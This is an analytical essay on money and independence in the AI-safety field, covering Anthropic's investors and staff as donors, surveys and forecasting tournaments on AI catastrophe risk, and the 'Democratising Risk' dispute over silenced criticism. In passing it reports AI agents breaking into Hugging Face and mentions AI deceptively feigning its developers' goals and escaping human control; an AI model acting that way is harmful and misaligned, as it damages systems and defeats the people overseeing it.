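| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Main donors to Open Philanthropy | Early investors; Moskovitz was a non-voting board observer |
| Jaan Tallinn | Donor to MIRI and FHI, co-founder of FLI | Early investor |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Donor to AI safety projects | His company FTX invested $500 million |
| Holden Karnofsky | Ran Open Philanthropy | Employee since January 2025, married to the president |
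| Joe Carlsmith | Led a research team at Open Philanthropy | Employee since November 2025 |

The OpenAI grant was a gift, but the money for Anthropic bought shares, so these donors could lose money if research on AI's dangers led to strict limits on Anthropic. Thiel and Tallinn had been in the same position with DeepMind, but the sums are now far larger. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Anthropic has made Tallinn a billionaire.

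FTX's stake no longer matters to the field. After FTX collapsed in a fraud, its administrators sold the shares for $884 million and used the money to repay customers (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*).

In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit so that they would not personally profit, according to a spokesperson's statement reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The non-profit can still give away more money if Anthropic prospers. The couple did not disclose which non-profit it is, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also pays for research on AI companies.

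Karnofsky's position is more awkward. Mathews and Goldman found that Anthropic had hired him without an announcement to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He reports to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, and not to his wife, Daniela Amodei. Strict rules could delay a product and so reduce the value of her shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that the seven co-founders hold nearly identical stakes. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and that 80% was worth $112 billion at the price at which Anthropic went public in November 2026. An equal seventh of their combined equity would be worth $20 billion at that price, of which Amodei would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion.

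For years, Karnofsky had publicly disclosed that he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, and that her pledge was not legally binding. When he first considered working on safety standards for AI companies, he said he might decide against it because of the conflict. He also argued that people with such conflicts could not be excluded from the discussion entirely, because so much of the expertise was inside the companies. This is a common defense of overlap in a small field, but by 2025 the field was no longer small. Anthropic could have found someone else to work on its rules, though perhaps nobody who had thought about the subject for as long.

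A subtler problem is that when moves like Carlsmith's become common, people at a funder know that the companies they assess may be their next employers. Carlsmith had led the team that examined the beliefs about AI behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, and he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains his reasons at length. He showed the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced his research.

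### Anthropic's staff as future donors

Anthropic's stock market debut could make its staff some of the largest donors to AI safety. The company employs about 5,300 people, and Pollard reports that it matches their gifts of shares with more shares. It also plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organizations. Much of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if only 1% of the co-founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion, more than three times what Open Philanthropy had granted for work on AI risk by 2023.

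Coefficient Giving is likely to direct some of this money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He described the potential donors from Anthropic as a bunch of individuals and said it was impossible to know how much they would give. He also argued that philanthropy should pay for oversight because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. However, oversight money that comes from those companies' shareholders is only partly independent of the companies.

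A research group that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares would lose income if its findings led a government to restrict Anthropic. Donors who work at the company might also prefer groups that want to make advanced AI safer over groups that want to stop it, which would create a selection effect. On the other hand, several thousand employees are unlikely to agree about everything, many joined because they were afraid of AI, and a charity can sell its shares and invest the money elsewhere.

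Charities cannot yet protect themselves in that way against a fall in the value of gifts they have not received. Many employees may not sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, closed its first day at about $1.76 trillion and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of November. At $1 trillion, the co-founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion instead of $112 billion. Any charity counting on these gifts has reason to hope for a high share price well before it gets any money.

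Charities that own Anthropic shares may not have a say in how the company behaves. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei cast the votes of charitable shareholders. The shares that Anthropic uses to match employees' gifts normally carry no votes.

So far the money has not won Anthropic the safety movement's approval. On the day the company went public, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Moskovitz has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic and the rest of the industry are moving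 too fast for society to control. This is strong evidence that Anthropic's wealth has not captured the whole field, but Coxon had already left his job when he protested, and large gifts from Anthropic's staff have barely begun.

The same donors' money also pays for scrutiny of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety group it had helped start. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two organizations to analyze the breach. A harsh report on OpenAI could in principle benefit Anthropic shareholders. OpenAI itself chose Redwood, which suggests it was not worried about bias, but the question of bias will come up more often if Anthropic's staff become major donors to such groups.

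Anthropic has its own safeguard, a trust that elects most of its directors and is supposed to keep the company in check. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". As of February 2025, two of them ran charities, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Evidence Action, that had received grants on GiveWell's recommendation. Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board. She takes no part in the board's decisions about the two trustees or their charities, so the risk to the trustees' independence is probably small. Outsiders can judge that risk because GiveWell still publishes its relationships.

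## Surveys and forecasts produced within the network

In 2016 Karnofsky relied on friends, a conference and 25 confidential conversations to learn what AI researchers thought about catastrophe. Surveys could provide better evidence by reaching hundreds or thousands of researchers with no tie to the network, but people in the network designed the best-known ones, and its donors paid for several of them. Supporters of AI safety often cite surveys to show that concern about catastrophe is widespread.

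### Bostrom's survey for *Superintelligence*

Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who also worked at FHI, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They published a short version of the results in 2014 and the full version in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). In the full version, they thank several FHI colleagues for their help but name no funder. At the time, FHI got most of its income from the Oxford Martin School.

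Respondents were asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
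|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

Müller had organized the philosophy conference, and the two men had organized or hosted the others, so two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended their events. Weighted by the number of replies, the conference groups gave existential catastrophe an average probability of about 22%, and the other groups about 7%. The overall figure of 18% therefore depended heavily on whom the two men invited. The choice of groups had much less effect on the dates, which differed by only ten years.

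In their invitation to the most-cited authors, Müller and Bostrom said that Bostrom would use the results in *Superintelligence* and gave the book's subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". Anyone who thought the subject silly had a good reason not to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To address this problem, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer, but only three replied. They compared these replies with the others on predicted dates but not on the likelihood of catastrophe, where the surveyed groups had differed most.

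Müller and Bostrom's abstract reported a chance of "about one in three" that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. The most-cited authors surveyed put that chance at 21% and the chance of a good or extremely good outcome at 60%. Müller and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution, but concluded that they were "reason enough" to research the effects of superintelligence, which was FHI's own work.

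### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's forecasting project, AI Impacts, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with collaborators from several institutions. Grace's team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. This removed the main fault of the earlier survey, whose organizers had chosen the respondents themselves. In 2023 the team added four venues and contacted about 20,000 people.

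The money still came from the network. AI Impacts had won its FLI grant in 2015. Open Philanthropy supported it in December 2016 and later added $100,000 over two years, paid through MIRI. Daniel Dewey, who had commented on drafts of Müller and Bostrom's paper, investigated the later grant. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, names Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, as funders of the two later surveys. It also thanks Tallinn, Tegmark, Beckstead and Carlsmith, among many others, for help.

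"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Bostrom did, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Took part | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 21% of those invited | 2061 | Median 5% |
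| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 9% |

A few very high estimates can pull up a mean but not a median. Müller and Bostrom reported means, so their 18% is comparable to the means of 14% and 9% here, not to the median of 5%. The 29 most-cited authors had given a mean of 8%, almost the same as the mean for the 2,704 people who answered this question in 2023.

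AI Impacts also pointed out that the 2016 survey's most comparable question gave a median date of 2057, later than the dates between 2035 and 2050 that earlier surveys had produced. An organization trying to please donors who feared AI would have had little reason to emphasize the later date.

### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the people invited to the survey did not take part, and researchers who worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Grace responds to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents $50. Human extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. In 2022, Grace also tried different logos on the invitations, including those of MIRI and FHI, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was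 not a careful experiment.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a cause, and their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety enthusiasts alone cannot have produced the 5% median.

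The defense is weaker against the possibility that skeptics stayed away. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. They were 58% of a 15% sample, so the median for everyone invited would be 5% or more only if about 49% of the non-respondents agreed with them:

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%

A difference of about ten percentage points between those who answered and those who didn't would be enough to push the true median below 5%. AI Impacts' checks make a large bias unlikely, but they could easily have missed one of that size. They also work better for the 2023 survey than for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished.

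Some of the biases the team could measure ran in opposite directions. Women answered at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also answered less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk.

In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents, or about 1,000 published AI researchers, put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Even if every non-respondent thought the risk was zero, it would still be true that some people who work on AI are worried. Grace says that correcting the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried was one of the main reasons for doing the survey.

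Other teams got broadly similar results when they asked similar questions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling company. In that poll, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. In AI Impacts' survey that year, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who answered, 36% agreed, but only 5% of the target population took part.

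A survey by outsiders is not necessarily more reliable. In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed roughly 50% more researchers than AI Impacts had. According to Grace, who runs the competing AI Impacts survey, they had a response rate of 4%, chose their population in a way readers could not check, and excluded a fifth of the completed responses.

The lowest estimate of the chance of catastrophe among these surveys of AI researchers came from a team close to the network, led by Baobao Zhang, who had co-written the 2016 paper with Grace. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the team's 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 (20%) took part. Of these and some people who had also answered in 2016, 373 answered the question about the long-run impact on humanity. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, less than half of AI Impacts'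 figure. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang's team had reworded many of the questions. The difference may therefore come from the wording rather than a change in what researchers believed.

### What an answer of 5% means

Grace's team tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. In 2023 it asked some of them when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and their combined answer was in 17 years. It asked others how likely such machines were by particular years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The team also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which ought to mean nearly the same as being able to do every task. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks.

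The single dates in the table also depend on choices made after the survey closed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the two main steps, which are fitting a curve to the three points each person gave and then combining everyone's curves into one. Both steps involve judgment. Müller and Bostrom's averages also depend on a simpler choice, which was to leave out the 28 people who said the chance would never reach 90%.

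Estimates of extinction risk may be even more sensitive to wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or about 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on a forum for effective altruists.

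Grace doubts that AI researchers make this mistake. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million would presumably type 0% or 1%, but many respondents gave 10% or more. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave about the same numbers as those who had not, or slightly higher ones. Grace also knew of no other test that had found such a large effect.

Even so, the 5% figure recurs suspiciously often. It was the public's median and the researchers' median in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, the researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but their median for an extremely bad outcome did not change. Considered estimates would probably have changed after news that large. Many respondents may have used 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". The same problem affects Grace's best argument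 against activist bias, because if the median is the same among people who have hardly thought about the question, it partly measures first impressions.

The figure also covers outcomes other than extinction. The main question was about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. The other questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their 2023 medians were 5% or 10% depending on the version. Grace lists this broad wording as a real limitation, because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

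### Which results get attention

Grace and colleagues present their findings more evenly than Müller and Bostrom did. Their abstract includes both the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones and the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. It omits that 55% of the researchers asked in 2023 thought other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, a finding that would please critics of the network. Most also rated Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem as important, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Both results are in the body of the paper, and the team has released its anonymized data, so a critic can easily publicize them.

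Grace denies that the survey flatters its funders. She writes that money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on those payments and then distort the results. This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, but easy funding also affects which questions get asked. Donors who fear AI will readily pay for surveys about catastrophe, so researchers have been asked about it repeatedly. A survey that asked them to rank work on extinction risk against dozens of other uses of research money would be less likely to find a sponsor in the network.

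AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, and in late 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. Grace had earlier criticized academic publishing as slow. Nothing suggests that she withheld the results because of what they showed.

Skeptics also choose headlines that favor their view, as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni did when he titled his own 2016 survey "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, a panel of experts whom it questions repeatedly about AI, has drawn the same complaint. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected that the institute's February 2026 blog post sounded more bullish about AI than the full report did. The dispute was about when AI would beat Good Judgment's own kind of forecaster, so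 the company had an obvious interest in the answer, but readers could check its complaint because the institute had published both documents.

### A tournament between experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Surveys take respondents about 15 minutes, whereas the institute wanted people to argue for months and have a reason to think hard. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions.

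The institute had its own ties to the network. Open Philanthropy is one of its funders, and two of the tournament's organizers, Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had published a paper that March as an FHI technical report. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to extreme risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

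The organizers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. These bonuses rewarded effort and an understanding of the other side, but they could not reward accurate forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.

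The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high, and the median specialist in existential risk as a whole put it at 4.75%. The last group had only 15 members, and the margin of error for the AI specialists' median ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

The experts were also closer to the network. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. It is hard to say how much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts this selection effect explains. People who already fear extinction have a reason to go to such meetups, so attendance may be a result of their views rather than a cause. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed were probably the most interested in the subject. The organizers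 also gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which anyone unsure what to answer could use as a guide.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite the incentives. Some participants blamed the format, in which they worked in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies.

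The institute then ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), an adversarial collaboration among 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The organizers chose participants for their disagreement, so the estimates don't represent specialists or superforecasters in general.

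Months of discussion did not raise the superforecasters' estimates, as it should have if the specialists had strong arguments that outsiders hadn't heard. Nor did contact with skeptical outsiders lower the specialists' estimates, as it might have if they had merely been repeating each other's opinions. The two sides most likely disagreed about something that arguments rarely settle, such as how often the world changes radically, but stubbornness would have produced much the same result.

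### How the predictions have held up

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress on four questions, the superforecasters by more. Three asked how well language models would score on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

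| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2 and 4 times the probability that superforecasters did. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they count as little more than one piece of evidence, favoring the experts' view of AI progress by somewhat more than 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only independent results would justify doing so.

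General optimism about technology may also partly explain why the experts did better on AI. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Superforecasters predicted that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. However, different specialists may have answered the two sets of questions. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and typical individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

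Longer-range forecasts are harder to score. Among people close to the network, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave 2040 in 2022 as her median date for transformative AI, while Karnofsky had given 2060 a year earlier. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey also gave 2060, but for high-level machine intelligence, which is not quite the same as transformative AI. Since then, most forecasts have moved earlier. The researchers' date had moved to 2047 by 2023, and Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved its median for general AI from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Before that, some researchers' forecasts had moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when Zhang's team went back in 2019 to people who had answered in 2016, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

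The trend supports those who expected AI to advance quickly, as most of the network did, but it doesn't confirm any particular date. The researchers' record is uneven too. AI Impacts asked about 18 specific tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and respondents in 2023 expected 15 of them to take longer than respondents had in 2016, even though they gave an earlier date for machines that could do everything.

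More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The organizers presumably wanted a judge who knew the subject and whom both sides would recognize, but Bostrom also wrote the network's best-known warning.

Being right about capabilities does not settle the chance of catastrophe, because the estimate has two parts:

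P(catastrophe) = P(very powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, if there is very powerful AI)

The scored questions bear mostly on the first part of the estimate, the chance that very powerful AI is developed. Suppose a superforecaster believes there is a 20% chance of such AI this century and a 2% chance that it would then cause extinction. The combined risk is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' actual median. If recent progress convinces this person that such AI is practically certain, the estimate rises to 2%, still below the specialists' 3%. When the organizers asked some superforecasters to assume that general or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%.

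A mathematics test cannot measure how likely a very capable system is to escape human control, or whether people would notice in time. Fast progress may make loss of control more likely by leaving less time to prepare, so the pace of progress and the risk are not wholly separate. But in the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks.

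## The claim that dependence on a few funders silenced criticism

Researchers risk little by expressing doubt in an anonymous survey that AI is dangerous, but a published critique carries its author's name, and the people who decide on that author's next grant can read it. In 2021, two early-career researchers inside the network reported that colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing such a critique. They gave the most detailed public account of a chilling effect in the study of existential risk, but it supports a narrower claim than it first appears to.

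### The argument of "Democratising Risk"

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, argued that a single school of thought, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", dominates the study of existential risk. It combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in people becoming "posthuman" beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists think that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

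These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction and a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that anyone could achieve. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. They cited a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. A survey of philosophers is weak evidence about the general public, and Cremer and Kemp called for more research on what ordinary people want from the future.

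They counted citations to show how dominant the approach was. Bostrom's two main papers had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while one of the few papers to offer an alternative had 24. They admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Bostrom's papers were published in 2002 and 2013 and the other in 2018, so part of the gap is due to age.

Their second complaint was about method. The standard definitions don't specify how much of humanity's potential must be lost, or how probable the loss must be, for something to count as an existential risk. Two careful analysts could therefore produce different lists of risks with no way to settle which was right. Most books on the subject examined hazards one at a time, whereas climate scientists also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are and whether the response to a danger might create new ones.

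Cremer and Kemp thought this method favored AI. Nobody can yet rule out the ways a future AI might kill everyone, so a writer can tell a fairly complete story about it. There is far more data on climate change, which limits the stories a writer can tell. Their example was *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. His estimate relied on a survey of machine learning researchers, so the book and the survey are not independent sources.

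Cremer and Kemp also asked why scholars who thought AI so dangerous rarely proposed stopping it. Ord recommended research on aligned AI instead, although people in the same field were often willing to halt risky experiments in biology. Cremer and Kemp suggested that techno-utopians might want AI too much to give it up. They recommended separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of why they matter, and putting proposed policies before assemblies of ordinary citizens.

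The objection about values matters less for AI than for some other topics. People can oppose human extinction without being transhumanists, and Cremer and Kemp accepted that most people would oppose it. The objection about method is more serious because it applies to anyone's estimate of the danger, whatever they think of posthumans.

### What happened before publication

At the end of 2021, Cremer described the paper's history in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. She called the paper the most emotionally draining one she and Kemp had ever written. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because Cremer and Kemp expected them to be skeptical. The two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them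 and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticized would be upset.

By Cremer's account, many of the reviewers behaved well and disagreed respectfully. Others accused her and her co-author of bad intentions or a lack of rigor. Some told them that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and then tried to prevent publication. These were often senior scholars, who said in private that criticizing central figures might cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

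Given that admission, the story is direct evidence that some influential people were afraid of funders, but not that any funder had punished a critic or would have done so. Cremer and Kemp kept the senior scholars anonymous to protect their privacy, so nobody else can ask them what they said or why they were worried. One reader asked what "tried to prevent" had meant in practice. The phrase could mean advising a junior colleague to wait or, far more seriously, threatening that colleague's job.

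Cremer also reported that reviewers' identification with effective altruism was the best predictor of how negatively they reacted. This fits her view that loyalty was distorting their judgment, but it could also be that people who know a set of ideas well are quicker to notice when a critic leaves out the standard replies.

### How funders and readers responded

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied while on holiday, after a quick look at the paper. He said he was sorry about what Cremer and Kemp had been through and offered to fund or otherwise support in-depth critical work on effective altruism and longtermism. This would include criticism of his own ideas, since they had named his forthcoming book as an example of the techno-utopian approach. He promised to try to consider suggestions by the end of January.

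Other people with influence over grants also offered reassurance. One wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any funding decision he made. Another commenter said that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, was also interested in paying for critiques. These promises were public, so breaking them would have been embarrassing. But they could not rule out unconscious bias, since a grantmaker may sincerely welcome dissent and still judge the dissenter's next proposal more harshly.

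A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy thought the scholars' fears made little sense. FHI employed dozens of researchers, and a single paper was unlikely to interrupt its steady flow of grants. CSER did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no funding from them to lose. He had spent years around the movement's leaders looking for a clear case of retaliation and had not found one.

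Cremer largely agreed with him. Her experience of Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that they would not retaliate, and she found the scholars' reasons for worrying unconvincing. But it concerned her that people with power over junior researchers' jobs and funding had believed in the threat and acted on it. They were guessing at what the funder wanted, and were probably wrong. Reassurance from the funder helps a great deal in such a case, but only if people hear it before they decide what to write.

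Several readers blamed the paper itself, complaining that it tried to cover too much and often asserted its conclusions with a citation or two instead of arguing for them. One was surprised that after more than 20 reviews it still did not present the case for "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. It also did not discuss how a democracy could represent people who don't exist yet.

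This led to an argument about what funders owe their critics. One reader said that funders should withhold money from people who consistently argue badly, especially if their ideas could do harm. Another replied that funders can't easily separate bad work from work they disagree with. Both points are reasonable, which makes disputes like this one hard to settle. A rejected critic will suspect retaliation, the funder will cite quality, and an outsider who sees only the rejection can't tell who is right.

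Cremer and Kemp (2024) published the paper as a 50-page chapter of the scholarly volume *An Anthology of Global Risk*, almost three years after they posted it online. The attempts to stop it had failed, but Cremer and Kemp had faced consequences that other people might not be willing to accept.

### Why silence is hard to measure

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and three publish serious criticism. The published record would look the same whether only those three had serious criticism or 30 did and 27 kept quiet.

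Testimony doesn't solve this, because it comes from the people who spoke. Their stories may understate the fear if they were braver than the others, or overstate it if they had worse experiences than most or were quicker to read hostility into ordinary disagreement. Cremer said that many effective altruists had thanked her privately for a paper they "would not dare to write", and that some agreed with her but asked her not to use their names. That is better evidence than her own story, because it concerns people who stayed silent, but it reached the public only through her.

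Anonymous criticism is just as ambiguous. In January 2023 a group of authors anonymously published a long critique of effective altruism that listed people's fear of losing funding among the movement's faults. When a defender asked for examples of suppressed work, they answered that a chilling effect naturally leaves few. He thought it circular to publish anonymously and then treat the anonymity as proof of danger. He had a point, since counting examples can't test a theory that is consistent with both many examples and none.

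A funder's records would be more informative, because they could show whether applicants do worse after they criticize it. But the number of critics would probably be so small that a funder could treat them quite unfairly without leaving a statistically convincing pattern. Suppose 30% of applicants normally get grants, and 20 known critics apply. Six should succeed. If only three do, the critics' success rate is half the normal one, yet luck alone would produce a result at least that bad about 11% of the time.

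A survey could ask about silence directly, as interviewers have done with nuclear policy researchers. It could protect people who are afraid to answer by using a method called randomized response. Each researcher secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they have withheld criticism for fear of losing money or work. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that researcher has withheld criticism. If 120 of 200 people say yes, about 100 of those answers came from the coin. The other 20 or so came from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, so an estimated 20% of researchers have kept quiet.

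Interviews would also help if they included people who could be harmed by criticizing a funder. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts. The interviewer asked them, among other things, what big mistakes the AI safety community had made, and told them to rely on their own view of the world rather than defer to others, which was a sensible precaution against correlated answers. But established experts are the least likely to fear a funder, so a study of whether people withheld criticism would need to include students and applicants.

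Some people may also censor themselves by avoiding forming a criticism in the first place. *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, by a writer who had studied machine learning, describes being afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, and therefore not really wanting to reach a conclusion. A survey about withheld criticism would not detect this, because the person has no criticism to withhold.

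### Criticism that funders paid for

Funders who wanted to suppress dissent would be unlikely to reward it. In 2022 organizers in effective altruism offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. The following year Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 for essays on when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. One winner argued that AI systems were less than 1% likely by default to pretend to share their developers' goals. Another argued that financial markets showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI soon.

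These prizes are strong evidence that the field's main funder tolerated doubts about the danger. It paid the winners and publicized their work even though they questioned the beliefs on which it based its AI grants.

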